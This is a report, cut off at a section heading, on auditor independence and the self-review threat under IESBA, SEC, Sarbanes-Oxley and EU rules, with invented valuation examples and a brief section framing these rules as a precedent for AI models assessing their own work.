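# Auditor Independence and the Self-Review Threat as a Precedent for AI Systems Assessing Themselves

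## What auditors do and why they must be independent

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and signs an audit opinion on whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Shareholders, lenders and others who cannot inspect the company's books rely on that opinion, so securities laws and professional codes require the auditor to be independent of the company. These rules address, among other dangers, self-review, in which auditors judge work that they or their firm did earlier. A related problem arises when companies and researchers have an AI system assess material that the same system produced, as they now often do.

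### Who prepares the accounts and who relies on them

A company's managers prepare its accounts. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted new rules on auditor independence. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* explains that the company is legally responsible for filing its accounts, and that the filing is deficient if the auditor who certified it was not independent. Managers know the business better than any outsider, and they have reasons to present it well. A company whose earnings fall short of analysts' forecasts can lose a large part of its market value, and the SEC observed that managers facing this risk put pressure on their auditors.

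Each figure in a company's accounts involves claims by the company, called assertions, which the auditor tests. If a balance sheet shows ten million dollars of inventory, the company is claiming that the goods exist, that it owns them and that they are worth that much. The auditor may count a sample in the warehouse, compare the count with the records, read the purchase contracts and check what similar goods sold for after the year's end. To test the amounts customers owe, the auditor may write to them.

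Auditors can check only part of a company's accounts by counting. Managers have to estimate, for example, how much customers will fail to pay next year, and the auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable or merely convenient. In a statement that the SEC quoted, four former SEC chairmen said that auditors seldom face black-and-white questions and that the danger lies in the "gray area", where pressure to side with the client is subtle.

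Audits serve large numbers of people who are far from the company being audited. According to the SEC, nearly half of American households had money in the stock market in 2000. Few of their members could have inspected a company's warehouse themselves. Yet the company pays the auditor. Some opponents of the 2000 rules argued that Congress had accepted conflicts of interest when it chose private firms with paying clients over a corps of government-paid auditors. The SEC replied that Congress had tolerated the small conflict that comes with any paying client, and that this did not justify larger ones.

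Accountants had long described their position in similar terms. Barr (1959), then the SEC's chief accountant, quoted Charles C. Reckitt, an early American practitioner, as saying that a public accountant "acknowledges no master but the public". A bookkeeper writes what his employer dictates. A public accountant may address his certificate to the president or the directors, but in Reckitt's view it is really for the company's current and potential stockholders.

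An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of an auditor's opinion depends on independence. Suppose that ten companies in a hundred publish seriously wrong accounts. An honest auditor examines all hundred, finds eight of the ten faulty sets and refuses to give those companies a clean opinion. He approves the other ninety-two, two of which have faulty accounts, so an investor who buys only into approved companies faces a risk of about 2 per cent instead of 10. An equally skilled but pliable auditor finds the same eight, but six of those companies persuade him to approve their accounts. He approves ninety-eight companies, eight of which have faulty accounts, and the investor's risk rises to about 8 per cent. If an auditor approved every company, the risk would be the full 10 per cent and his opinion would give the investor no information, however carefully he had checked the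 accounts.

Investors cannot tell from an auditor's signature whether the auditor is honest or easily swayed, which is why the rules cover more than honesty.

### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides independence into two parts. It defines both in its code of ethics, which the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) reprints for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

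Auditors have independence of mind when they can reach a conclusion without influences that compromise their professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the firm, or a member of the audit team, had lost integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism.

This third party is imaginary. As IESBA describes him, he need not be an accountant, but he has enough knowledge and experience to understand the accountant's conclusions and evaluate them impartially. He considers the facts that the accountant knew, or should reasonably have known, at the time. The test therefore excludes hindsight and the views of someone who distrusts every auditor. The accountant must ask whether the third party would probably reach the same conclusions. The accountant whose independence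 is in doubt is the first to apply the test, so it would be weak if regulators and disciplinary bodies could not apply it again afterwards.

The SEC's version uses a reasonable investor instead of a third party. Under its general standard, the Commission will not recognise an accountant as independent if he is not capable of objective and impartial judgement on all the issues in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that he is not. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents American audit firms, noted that later amendments to the SEC's independence rules left this standard unchanged.

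The investor in the example needs an auditor who is independent in mind, one who is honest rather than pliable. Auditors must also appear independent because nobody can inspect their minds. The SEC wrote in 2000 that direct proof of bias would take a confession or some way of recording the auditor's thoughts. Outsiders usually have only circumstantial evidence. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan District Attorney, told the Commission at its hearings that in most of his cases he had found it impossible to tell whether money had played a part in the auditor's opinion. Auditors themselves may not know whether they are biased. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke at the same hearings of influences that auditors do not consciously notice, which even an honest auditor could not report.

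A rule about appearances alone would fail in a different way. An auditor with no ties to his client might still approve the accounts without checking them properly because he was tired or liked the finance director. Outsiders would have no reason to be suspicious, but the opinion would be worth little.

Some accountants and firms urged the SEC to drop the appearance test, arguing that "what a reasonable investor would conclude" is vague. The SEC answered that a test of independence in fact alone would be vaguer still, because it would depend on the private workings of one person's mind, while a reasonable investor judges circumstances that anyone can check. This is a good answer, but a rule based on circumstances will sometimes disqualify an auditor who would have judged fairly. The Commission accepted this partly because, besides good audits, it wanted investors to have confidence in them.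 It cited the Supreme Court, which had held that accurate accounts are not enough and that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

### Five threats to independence

IESBA groups the many reasons an auditor can lose objectivity into five threats. The examples below come from its code, as reprinted by ACCA.

- Self-interest: the accountant owns a direct financial interest in the client.
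- Self-review: the accountant sets up a client's financial systems and then issues a report on how well they operate.
- Advocacy: the accountant acts for the client in a lawsuit or a dispute with somebody else.
- Familiarity: a member of the audit team has worked with the same client for many years.
- Intimidation: the client threatens to dismiss the accountant because they disagree on a professional matter.

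The same facts can create several threats at once, and self-interest and self-review are easy to confuse. If an accountant checks earlier work by a member of his own firm and discovers a significant error, IESBA lists the discovery under self-interest. The danger at that point is that he will prefer to keep quiet about the error. Self-review, in the strict sense, concerns whether he evaluates the earlier work properly in the first place.

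The SEC works from a shorter list. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the Commission first considers whether a relationship or service gives the accountant and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, has the accountant audit his own work, makes him act as the client's manager or employee, or makes him the client's advocate. Self-review and advocacy appear on both lists, but the SEC's has no separate entry for familiarity or intimidation, which have to be covered by its general standard. The SEC first proposed including the four factors in the rule itself, but moved them to an introductory note after some commenters objected that they were too general to apply.

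An accountant who identifies a threat can remove its cause, apply a safeguard (an action that reduces the threat to an acceptable level), or decline the work. If the client is a company with many outside investors, the rules forbid some services outright.

### Who writes the rules

IESBA writes the international code but cannot discipline anyone for breaking it. The code takes effect when national legislators, regulators or professional bodies adopt it, and they may add to it. For instance, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales based its current code on the text IESBA issued in October 2025 (ICAEW, 2026) and prints its own additional requirements in shaded boxes. Its code has applied since 1 July 2026.

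In the United States, the SEC sets independence rules for the auditors of companies that file accounts with it. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB, which the SEC oversees, writes auditing standards and inspects the firms that audit public companies.

The PCAOB is reconsidering its standards. *PCAOB requests comments on standard setting* (Hagy, 2026) reported in June that the board was asking the public what it should work on next. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reported that, earlier the same month, the board had proposed to rescind some of the quality control standards it adopted in 2024. One of them requires the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. Quality control is a separate subject from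 independence, but this dispute raises the familiar question of whether a firm's own evaluation of its systems is good enough without an outsider.

### Models, instances and judges

In this report, an AI model is a program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer, a summary or computer code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets the weights. Software repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of examples, measures how far its output falls short of a target and adjusts the weights slightly. Later stages of training often favour the kinds of answer that human raters, or other models, have scored highly. The developer is the company that trains the model.

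A person who starts a session with a model gets an instance, which is one running copy with its own context. The context is the text available to that copy during the session: the person's instructions, any documents they supplied and whatever the model has written so far. A fresh context holds nothing from earlier sessions. Thousands of instances of one model can run at once with the same weights but different contexts. Successive or related models from one developer that share data, methods or weights form a model family.

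People also use models to grade answers. A researcher gives a model one or two answers and instructions for marking them, and the model returns a score or picks the better answer. Researchers call such a model a judge, and they use it because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge may come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer, or from the same family. It may also be the same model, either in a fresh context or in the session where it wrote the answer.

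A person can ask a model to list its own flaws, state whether a round of training achieved its purpose, or judge whether it is fit for continued use. Developers have practical reasons to want such reports, just as a company might want its bookkeeper to audit the books because he already knows them.

IESBA's examples of self-review include an accountant who relies on technology that he or his firm designed using their own knowledge, expertise or judgement. The reviewer in that example is still a person who can lose a licence and who belongs to an identifiable firm with a boundary. With a model, it is unclear what corresponds to the firm, which earlier work counts as the model's own, and whether it has anything like a state of mind that an interest could bias. The auditing rule was developed for people, and it relies on facts that an outsider can check instead of trying to judge an auditor's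 state of mind. What can anyone who asks an AI to assess itself learn from that approach?

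## The self-review threat: its definition and the test for it

IESBA defines self-review largely by facts an outsider can check, such as who did the earlier work and how the auditor will use it now. The code that ACCA reprints defines it twice, once for all the work accountants do and once for audit firms that sell other services to the companies they audit.

### The definition, clause by clause

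In the general version, self-review is the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate" the results of an earlier judgement or activity. It applies only if the accountant, or someone else in the same firm or employing organisation, did the earlier work and the accountant will rely on it when forming a current judgement.

The words "will not appropriately evaluate" describe a risk, which exists as soon as an accountant is due to review the earlier work, even if the work is flawless and the accountant would review it well. IESBA does not define an appropriate evaluation, but its guidance on internal audit suggests a standard. When a firm that has done internal audit work for a client later uses the results in its own audit, IESBA is concerned that the audit team will be less sceptical than if people outside the firm had done the work. On this view, auditors evaluate their own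 work appropriately when they treat it as they would a stranger's. Being harsher on it, perhaps to prove their honesty, would also fail this standard, though leniency is plainly the main worry.

The earlier work can be "an activity performed" as well as a judgement, so it need not have required much thought. A firm that keeps a client's ledgers may make few decisions, but IESBA finds a self-review threat whenever that bookkeeping might affect the accounts the firm audits. Minor tasks such as typing documents or tracking filing dates do not usually create a threat. Preparing tax returns usually does not either, because the preparer mainly arranges past figures under settled law and the tax authority can review the result.

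The threat can arise even when someone else in the accountant's firm did the earlier work, including someone he has never met. Work by the client's own staff or by an unrelated firm normally falls outside the definition. But if an accountant prepared a company's inventory figures as its employee, then joined the audit firm and now has to evaluate those figures, IESBA sees a threat here too, because the work is his own.

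Finally, a self-review threat requires that the accountant will rely on the earlier work. A firm that helps a client recruit staff does not usually produce anything its auditors will use as evidence. IESBA lists self-interest, familiarity and intimidation as possible threats from recruiting work, but not self-review.

The version for audit firms applies only when the earlier work was part of a non-assurance service (work other than auditing, such as bookkeeping or valuation) and the present work is an audit. But it is wider in one way, because the earlier work may come from anyone in the firm or in a network firm, a separate firm that cooperates closely with it.

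### The two-part test

Before an audit firm provides a non-assurance service to a client, IESBA requires it to determine whether the service might create a self-review threat. The firm does this by evaluating whether there is a risk that both of these things will happen:

- What the service produces will enter or influence the client's accounting records, the company's own checks on its financial figures (its internal controls) or the accounts on which the firm will give its opinion.
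- During the audit of those accounts, the audit team will evaluate or rely on judgements that the firm or a network firm made, or activities it performed, in providing the service.

The firm applies the test before anyone can know whether the work will contain an error. The test's phrase "evaluate or rely" is also broader than the definition, which mentions only reliance. Auditors who plan to redo a colleague's calculation from scratch may not intend to rely on it, but they will evaluate it, so the test still applies to them, however thorough they promise to be.

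An invented example shows how the test works. A food company buys a biscuit maker, must now show a value for the biscuit brand in its accounts, and asks its audit firm to provide one. The firm's valuers estimate how much the company saves by owning the name instead of paying a royalty to use it. The biscuits sell for $100m a year and the valuers decide that a fair royalty is 4 per cent, so the saving is $4m a year. They treat the saving as permanent and discount it at 10 per cent, which gives a value of $4m ÷ 0.10 = $40m. Better evidence would have supported a royalty of 3 per cent and a value of $30m. The company enters $40m in its accounts. Some months later, an audit team from the same firm has to decide whether the brand is worth that much.

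This case meets both parts of the test, because the firm's figure is in the accounts and the audit team has to evaluate it. The $10m error comes from a single judgement, so the team will find it only by asking whether the 4 per cent royalty rate was reasonable. If the team wants expert advice on royalties, the obvious people to ask are the colleagues who chose that rate. The threat would be the same if the brand were worth exactly $40m, since the test does not depend on whether the valuers were right.

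Now suppose that the directors wanted the valuation only to decide what price to ask a possible buyer for the brand. No sale follows, and the accounts carry the brand at an unrelated appraiser's figure. The firm's valuation neither forms part of the accounts nor affects them, so the first part of the test is not met and the service creates no self-review threat. The firm would have to be confident of this before doing the valuation, because the client's finance staff might later use it in the accounts.

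The two-part test alone would miss the problem in a variation of this case. Suppose the audit team, checking the appraiser's figure, finds its own firm's $40m figure in the files and treats it as confirmation. The firm's work is still not in the accounts, so the first part of the test is not met. But the team is relying on its colleagues' earlier judgement, which is what the general definition describes. IESBA covers this by also requiring firms to look for any threat under its general framework.

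A case in which only the second part fails is harder to construct. Suppose the food company uses the $40m valuation to work out a charge that its biscuit division pays to its head office. The charge goes through the accounting records but cancels out in the published accounts, and it doesn't affect tax or anyone's bonus. The audit team has no reason to evaluate the valuation or rely on it, so there is no self-review threat. Such cases must be rare, because auditors spend their time evaluating what companies put in their records.

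The threat can also pass with time. Suppose the firm valued the brand before it became the company's auditor, and another firm audited the accounts in which the $40m first appeared. IESBA then treats the threat as gone, or as reduced to an acceptable level. The brand may still be worth only $30m, but an auditor who had no part in the valuation has had a chance to examine it.

Neither part of the test depends on how much judgement the work required. If the firm had valued government bonds from published prices, both parts would be met, although any two competent valuers would reach almost the same figure and a lenient reviewer would have little to overlook. IESBA makes some allowance for this in its rules on valuations for tax purposes. Such a valuation creates no self-review threat if its assumptions are set by law or widely accepted. The same is true if the valuers use generally accepted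 or legally prescribed methods and a tax authority or similar regulator reviews the result.

### How self-review differs from self-interest and familiarity

An auditor can have a stake in the outcome without having done any of the work under review. Suppose an unrelated appraiser valued the brand at $40m and the auditor owns a thousand shares in the food company. If the auditor insists on $30m, the share price may fall and he could lose money. He faces a self-interest threat but no self-review threat. Under the SEC's rule, an accountant is not independent if the firm, anyone in the firm whom the rule covers, or a member of that person's immediate family has any direct investment in the client.

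The opposite case is a retired valuer who values the brand as a favour to a small family company and later audits its accounts, also without pay. He owns no shares, wants no more work, and nobody will ever learn who did the valuation. He has almost nothing to gain or lose, but he is still badly placed to find the error. He chose 4 per cent because the brand reminded him of certain others, and he will probably think of the same ones when he checks the figure. The other auditor could remove his conflict by selling his shares, but the retired valuer has nothing to sell that would remove his.

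Pride makes the self-interest and self-review threats harder to separate. IESBA's definition of self-interest covers "a financial or other interest", and an auditor's wish not to have been wrong could count as one. An auditor who half suspects he made a mistake and avoids looking into it may therefore face both threats, while one who cannot see his mistake faces only self-review.

In its 2000 proposal on auditor independence, the SEC asked whether an auditor whose own firm had valued a client's assets would review the valuation diligently and objectively, and whether he would tell the client's managers if he found a problem. It also asked whether investors would believe he had judged fairly, even if he had. In the biscuit example, self-review affects whether the audit team concludes that the brand is worth $30m rather than $40m, and self-interest affects whether it then tells a paying client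 that the team's own firm overvalued the brand by a third. The SEC's last question concerns independence in appearance, and it would remain even if the team reviewed the valuation objectively and reported the error.

Familiarity is the threat that an accountant will be too sympathetic to a client's interests, or too accepting of its work, because of a long or close relationship. Suppose the food company's finance director chose the 4 per cent herself, and the auditor accepts it because he has worked with her for nine years and has always found her careful. He faces a familiarity threat but not a self-review threat, because the judgement he is reviewing is hers. In the original example, the audit team would face a self-review threat even if it were new to the client and had never spoken to the firm's valuers.

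Friendship between colleagues can add a familiarity threat to the self-review threat. IESBA lists a close relationship between an accountant and the colleague he asks to review his work as a source of familiarity. Such a reviewer would have two reasons to be lenient, because the work comes from his own firm and from his friend.

### Advice given during the audit

Auditors often tell clients how to correct their accounts. Suppose the food company valued the brand itself at $40m, but the audit team concludes that it is worth $30m. The team proposes an entry reducing the figure, and the company adopts it. The accounts now contain a number that came from the auditors, who must give an opinion on those accounts. On a literal reading of the test, the advice has affected the accounts and the auditors will rely on their own judgement when they sign.

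IESBA accepts that advice can create a self-review threat, and for public interest entities (companies, such as listed ones, in which many outsiders have a stake) it forbids services that might create one. But it makes an exception for advice on matters that arise during the audit. A firm may propose correcting entries, help resolve differences between two sets of records, or recommend better controls. It must not make decisions that belong to the client's managers, and it must still deal with any other threats the advice creates, such as self-interest.

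This exception is easy to defend, because without it an auditor who found the $10m error could refuse to approve the accounts but could not explain how to correct them. Unlike the valuers' original figure, the correction came from testing the company's own view of the brand's value against evidence. If the finance director had left the line blank and asked the audit team to fill it in, the team would have been supplying a valuation, which the exception does not cover.

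A permitted correction still involves some self-review. The auditors may have overshot, so that the brand is really worth $35m, and they are unlikely to check their own correction as hard as they checked the client's figure. IESBA requires firms that use the exception to address threats "other than self-review threats", which suggests that it tolerates the remaining self-review because it thinks the advice is worth having.

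### A colleague in another office

If the valuers work in Singapore and the audit team works in Manchester, the team has no personal stake in the 4 per cent and may not know the valuers' names. The definition still applies because the valuers belong to the firm. If the two offices are legally separate companies, whether it applies depends on whether they form a network. IESBA looks at whether cooperating firms share such things as profits, ownership, quality policies, a business strategy, a name, or a significant part of their staff and resources. Firms that only refer work to each other are not a network, and firms that share only an audit manual or a training course probably are not either.

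It is sensible to draw the line around the firm, because colleagues may defer to the firm's own experts and a mistake by one office can damage the reputation of all of them. Organisational ties are also easy for an outsider to verify. But they are only a rough guide to whether two people think alike and will make the same mistake. An auditor from an unrelated firm who learned about royalties from the same textbook as the valuers might accept 4 per cent just as readily, and IESBA's definition would not cover him.

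### The same client year after year

IESBA does not treat repeated audits as a self-review problem, although the general definition seems to cover them. An auditor who approved the $40m brand value last year has to consider this year whether the brand is still worth that much, and he will be tempted to rely on his earlier judgement. IESBA discusses repeated audits under familiarity, since the auditor may grow too close to the managers or too used to the accounts, and under self-interest, since he may fear losing an old client. The two-part test does not apply either, because last year's audit was not a non-assurance service.

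Repeated audits probably don't count as a self-review threat because, if they did, a firm could never audit the same public interest entity two years running, and each new auditor would have to learn the business from the beginning. IESBA describes understanding the client as fundamental to audit quality. It limits how long individual partners can stay on audits of these entities, but it does not require the firm to leave.

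Before a firm issues its opinion on certain audits, another accountant reviews the team's main judgements. If that reviewer used to lead the audit, IESBA classes the threat as self-review, and international quality standards make him wait at least two years before he can take on the role. His position is similar to that of a partner who re-examines his own conclusions from last year. The difference seems to be that outsiders rely on the reviewer for a fresh view, while they expect the partner to know the company well.

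### How other standards describe the problem

Under the SEC's 2000 proposal, an accountant would not be independent if he "audits the accountant's own work" during the engagement. In the later rule, the SEC considers whether a relationship or service "places the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work". Both phrases describe the auditor's position, not how well the auditor will behave in it. IESBA instead defines the threat as a danger of poor evaluation, so it also has to supply a test for when that danger is present. The SEC's phrase does not specify whose work counts as the accountant's own, but its discussion of valuations shows concern about a firm's auditors reviewing the firm's appraisals, so a colleague's work counts.

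Internal auditors define the threat more narrowly. They are usually employees who check a company's operations for its managers and board, so they cannot be independent of it in the way an outside auditor can. Their profession's standards therefore concentrate on objectivity. A course handout from MUBS, a business school in Uganda, summarises the relevant standard and describes "self-review bias" as a lack of critical perspective when reviewing one's own work. This description concerns the auditor's own attitude and doesn't mention colleagues. The handout also uses "familiarity bias" differently, to mean making assumptions based on past experience. That fits the auditor who approved the $40m last year better than anything in IESBA's list.

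Attitudes are hard to observe, so internal auditors also need rules about circumstances. The Chartered IIA, the British and Irish institute for the profession, tells them to recognise and avoid or mitigate "actual, potential, and perceived impairments to objectivity". *Scenario Practice for Ethics and Professionalism*, a study guide from Open Exam Prep, tells candidates to think of self-review bias and a twelve-month rule when a question mentions an auditor who designed a control last year or used to manage the department. Both examples concern the auditor's past work, which an outsider could check.

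Government auditors in the United States follow the Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), often called the Yellow Book, for audits of federal, state and local programmes. In an older edition's general standards, GAO's *Chapter 3*, the test was whether an impairment affected independence or "can be perceived to affect" it. This is broader than IESBA's test for self-review because it does not require the auditor to be relying on earlier work. It would cover an auditor who had valued a city's land and then audited the city's accounts, but also one with a cousin in the mayor's office. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives an example closer to self-interest, in which an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit it.

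Under the older edition, an auditor with an impairment was normally supposed to decline the work. However, a law may require a government audit office to do the work anyway, a problem private firms rarely face. In that case, the office had to disclose the impairment and change its usual statement that it had followed the standards.

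## When the rules forbid self-review and when they allow safeguards

The rules on self-review threats depend mainly on the client. If the client is a public interest entity, IESBA forbids the audit firm from providing a service that would create the threat. For other clients, the firm can often provide the service if it applies safeguards. IESBA counts every publicly traded company, deposit-taking bank and insurer as a public interest entity, and national regulators can add others, such as pension funds or public utilities.

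### Safeguards for other clients

The code that ACCA reprints gives three examples of safeguards. The firm can have staff outside the audit team perform the service. It can ask someone who took no part in the service to review the service or the audit work. For some matters, it can ask an outside authority, such as a tax office, to approve the result in advance.

Suppose a family-owned furniture maker asks its auditors to calculate its monthly wages from timesheets it has already approved. IESBA allows this because the work is routine and the client has made the decisions. A payroll clerk at the firm, who is not on the audit team, uses last year's pension rate by mistake. Using separate staff works well as a safeguard here because the audit team can check the rate against the pension scheme's documents, as it would for any client. It would work less well for the biscuit brand, where the team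 would have to challenge its colleagues' opinion that 4 per cent was a fair royalty.

IESBA makes a similar distinction. Even for a private client, a firm may not do bookkeeping that takes real professional judgement, or a valuation that is both highly subjective and material (large enough to influence people who use the accounts). The $40m brand valuation would probably be forbidden at all but the largest private companies. When no safeguard is good enough, the firm must change the service, refuse or end it, or give up the audit.

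The firm's own people carry out most of these safeguards, and the firm decides whether they are enough. The firm must record the threat and its response so a regulator can examine the decision later, but the client's lenders will not normally see that record.

### The ban for public interest entities

IESBA holds that if a service to a public interest entity creates a self-review threat, the threat "cannot be eliminated" and no safeguard can reduce it to an acceptable level. A firm must therefore refuse any service to such an entity that might create this threat under the two-part test.

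IESBA's reason is that people with a stake in these entities have "heightened expectations" of the auditor's independence, which affect what a reasonable third party would conclude. This reason concerns outsiders more than auditors, since a valuer's colleague is no worse at spotting a doubtful royalty rate after the client lists its shares. A bank that lends to a family company can ask the owners how the auditors dealt with a valuation, but someone with fifty shares in a listed company usually cannot.

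Where IESBA expressly forbids a service, a firm cannot provide it on the grounds that the amounts are immaterial. For example, a listed company's auditors may not keep the books of a subsidiary that makes only a thousandth of the group's sales. Until IESBA tightened the rules in 2021, firms could do some valuation and similar work for public interest entities if it had no material effect on the accounts.

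An audit firm cannot decide alone that a service is harmless. Before providing a service to a public interest entity, or to a company that controls the entity or that the entity controls, the firm must explain its conclusion to the entity's board or audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit. The directors can agree in advance to a general policy covering some services. If they disagree with the firm's conclusion, the firm must decline the service or end the audit.

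A firm may also have done forbidden work before it became the auditor. IESBA lets it accept the audit if it stops the work first and deals with the threat well enough to satisfy a reasonable third party. IESBA's examples of dealing with the threat all involve outsiders. The previous auditor may have examined the work, an accountant from outside the firm may review the new firm's first audit, or the client may hire another firm to evaluate or redo the service and take responsibility for the result. For other clients, the examples also include keeping the people who did the work off the audit team.

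### The American ban, before and after Enron

The SEC reached a similar ban in stages. Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence* describes the SEC's 2000 rule as a compromise with some of the largest accounting firms, because the Commission had at first favoured outright prohibitions. The rule listed nine services as inconsistent with independence, but the SEC or the profession's own bodies already restricted seven of them. Firms could still do up to 40 per cent of a large client's internal audit work and, under certain conditions, design its financial systems.

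Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, still presented the rule as an attempt to restructure the accounting profession. The rule had one new effect on every listed client, which now had to publish what it paid its auditors for audits and for other work. The SEC also gave audit firms until 5 August 2002 to end valuations and internal audit work that earlier rules had allowed.

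Enron collapsed before that date. The Houston energy company had used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts. For 2000, Enron reported paying Andersen $25m for the audit and $27m for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of the company's internal auditing. A committee of Enron's directors reported in 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7m for advice on two groups of partnerships, LJM and Chewco. Andersen's auditors therefore had to judge the accounting for deals on which their firm had advised.

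Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing an official investigation by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had long stopped auditing listed companies. The case is weaker evidence about self-review than its fame suggests. Andersen earned $52m a year from Enron, which gave it a strong reason to please its client regardless of who planned the partnerships, and it is unclear from the accounts whether self-review or the fees caused the harm.

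Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, six days before the SEC's deadline for valuations and internal audit work. Section 201 bars a firm from providing eight specific kinds of service to a listed company it audits, along with any other service that the PCAOB forbids by regulation. All other non-audit services, including tax work, need the audit committee's approval in advance.

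The SEC put the Act into effect in 2003. According to FindLaw, the SEC's rules removed earlier exceptions, but the agency dropped a suggestion that it might forbid certain tax services. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* summarises other changes, including a ban on paying audit partners for selling the client services other than audit, review and similar work.

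### Which bans rest on self-review

The table sets the American list beside the European Union's, which is in Article 5 of Regulation 537/2014 and has applied since June 2016.

| Section 201 service | Main threat | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Self-review | On the list, along with payroll |
| Designing and installing financial information systems | Self-review | On the list, along with designing internal controls over financial information |
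| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | Self-review | Valuations on the list |
| Actuarial services | Self-review | On the list, as a form of valuation |
| Internal audit work | Self-review | On the list |
| Management functions and human resources | Acting as the client's manager | Any part in management or decision-making on the list, and some human resources work |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Shared interest with the client, or advocacy | Dealing in or underwriting its shares on the list, and most work on its financing |
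| Legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit | Advocacy | Acting as general counsel, negotiator or advocate on the list |
| Anything else the PCAOB forbids | Varies | Member states may add services |

The wording of the SEC's rule supports this division. For the five services in the table whose main threat is self-review, a firm may do the work if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not examine the results. That exception would not fit a lawyer who argues the client's case in court, because the objection there is that he has taken the client's side. According to FindLaw, the SEC also forbids services that its rules do not name if they would lead auditors to audit their own work.

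The European list is longer, mainly because it includes most tax work. However, member states may allow some tax services and valuations if they have no material effect on the accounts and the auditor explains the estimated effect to the audit committee. For these services, European law therefore accepts the materiality argument that IESBA rejects. It is stricter about systems and internal controls, and bars the auditor from designing them in the year before the first audited year as well. It also limits fees for permitted services to 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years, a rule better suited to the self-interest threat than to self-review.

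### Waiting periods

Under the Global Internal Audit Standards, the profession's international rules, an individual internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. For example, someone who ran the purchasing department until March should not audit it that September.

IESBA's rules for outside auditors bar a person from the audit team if he held a post with significant influence over the company's accounts during the period under audit. If he left before that period began, the audit firm must consider his old position, his new role and how long ago he left. A colleague's review of his work on the audit may be a sufficient safeguard.

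A year away gives the business time to change and lets other people take over the decisions. It also gives outsiders a date they can check. But the one-year length is a convention, and a purchasing manager may defend a contract he signed two years ago as warmly as one he signed last spring.

American and international rules also require audit partners to rotate off clients. The SEC limits partners to five or seven consecutive years on one client, depending on their role. IESBA allows seven years in total, after which the lead partner must stay off that client's audit for five years.

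### The SEC's case against PwC

In September 2019 the SEC settled a case against PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the four largest audit firms, and its partner Brandon Sprankle. According to the SEC, PwC had designed and installed software connected with an audit client's financial reporting, and its staff had made decisions that belonged to the client's managers. The SEC also found that PwC had done non-audit work for fifteen audit clients without properly explaining the work to their audit committees and discussing its effect on independence, as a PCAOB rule requires.

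PwC paid more than $7.9m, including a $3.5m penalty. Sprankle paid $25,000 and lost the right to practise before the SEC, but could apply for reinstatement after four years. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC did not need to show that the software was faulty or that the client's accounts were wrong, because the offence was doing the work while auditing the company.

### Technology that the audit firm supplies

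PwC's staff worked on the client's software, but an audit firm can also supply software for the client to run. Suppose the auditors license the food company a program that values brands. The finance staff type in the biscuit sales, the program applies a 4 per cent royalty rate that the firm's valuers chose, and the company enters the resulting $40m in its accounts. If licensing the program amounts to providing a valuation service, IESBA applies the same rules as if the valuers had written a report. The rules also apply if the firm sells the program to a consultant who uses it to serve the firm's audit clients. Without this provision, a firm could avoid the ban by licensing software that produces the valuation.

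An audit firm can also create a self-review threat by installing, maintaining or updating a client's accounting software, even if another company wrote it. The firm may have chosen settings that determine how the client records its sales, and the audit team would then have to evaluate those choices.

IESBA objects to hosting for a different reason, which is that an audit firm takes on management's job if it provides a client's backup service or stores the client's records so that the client's own set is incomplete. Firms may not do this for any audit client, whatever its size, but they may receive a client's files in order to audit them.

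When a smaller client wants automated bookkeeping, IESBA tells the firm to consider what the technology does and whether it depends on the firm's expertise or judgement, because an automated task is not necessarily routine. A program that calculates depreciation from rates the client has chosen does little more than arithmetic. But a program that sorts spending into repairs, which reduce this year's profit, and improvements, which reduce profit gradually over several years, may rely on the firm's judgement for every entry.

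### The rules in force and the changes under discussion

IESBA's ban remains in force in the 2025 edition of its code. Provisions on using the work of outside experts take effect on 15 December 2026. In the United States, section 201 and the SEC's list still apply. Amendments in 2020 mainly narrowed the rules on companies connected to an audit client.

The SEC is reviewing its independence rules. Kurt Hohl, its chief accountant, has said that the framework may have to adapt to business relationships that involve AI (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025*, 2026). In June 2026 he denied that the SEC wanted to weaken the rules (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). Under his plan, the staff will first update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB to align its independence rules with the SEC's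 (Center for Audit Quality, *Conversation with SEC Leaders*, 2026). Changes to the SEC's own rules may follow, but the Commission will not propose any before 2027.

Hohl has suggested that, because the SEC is responsible for independence, the PCAOB could revise or rescind some ethics rules it adopted temporarily more than two decades ago (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026). In November the SEC approved the PCAOB's amended quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

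### A flat ban or a judgement in each case

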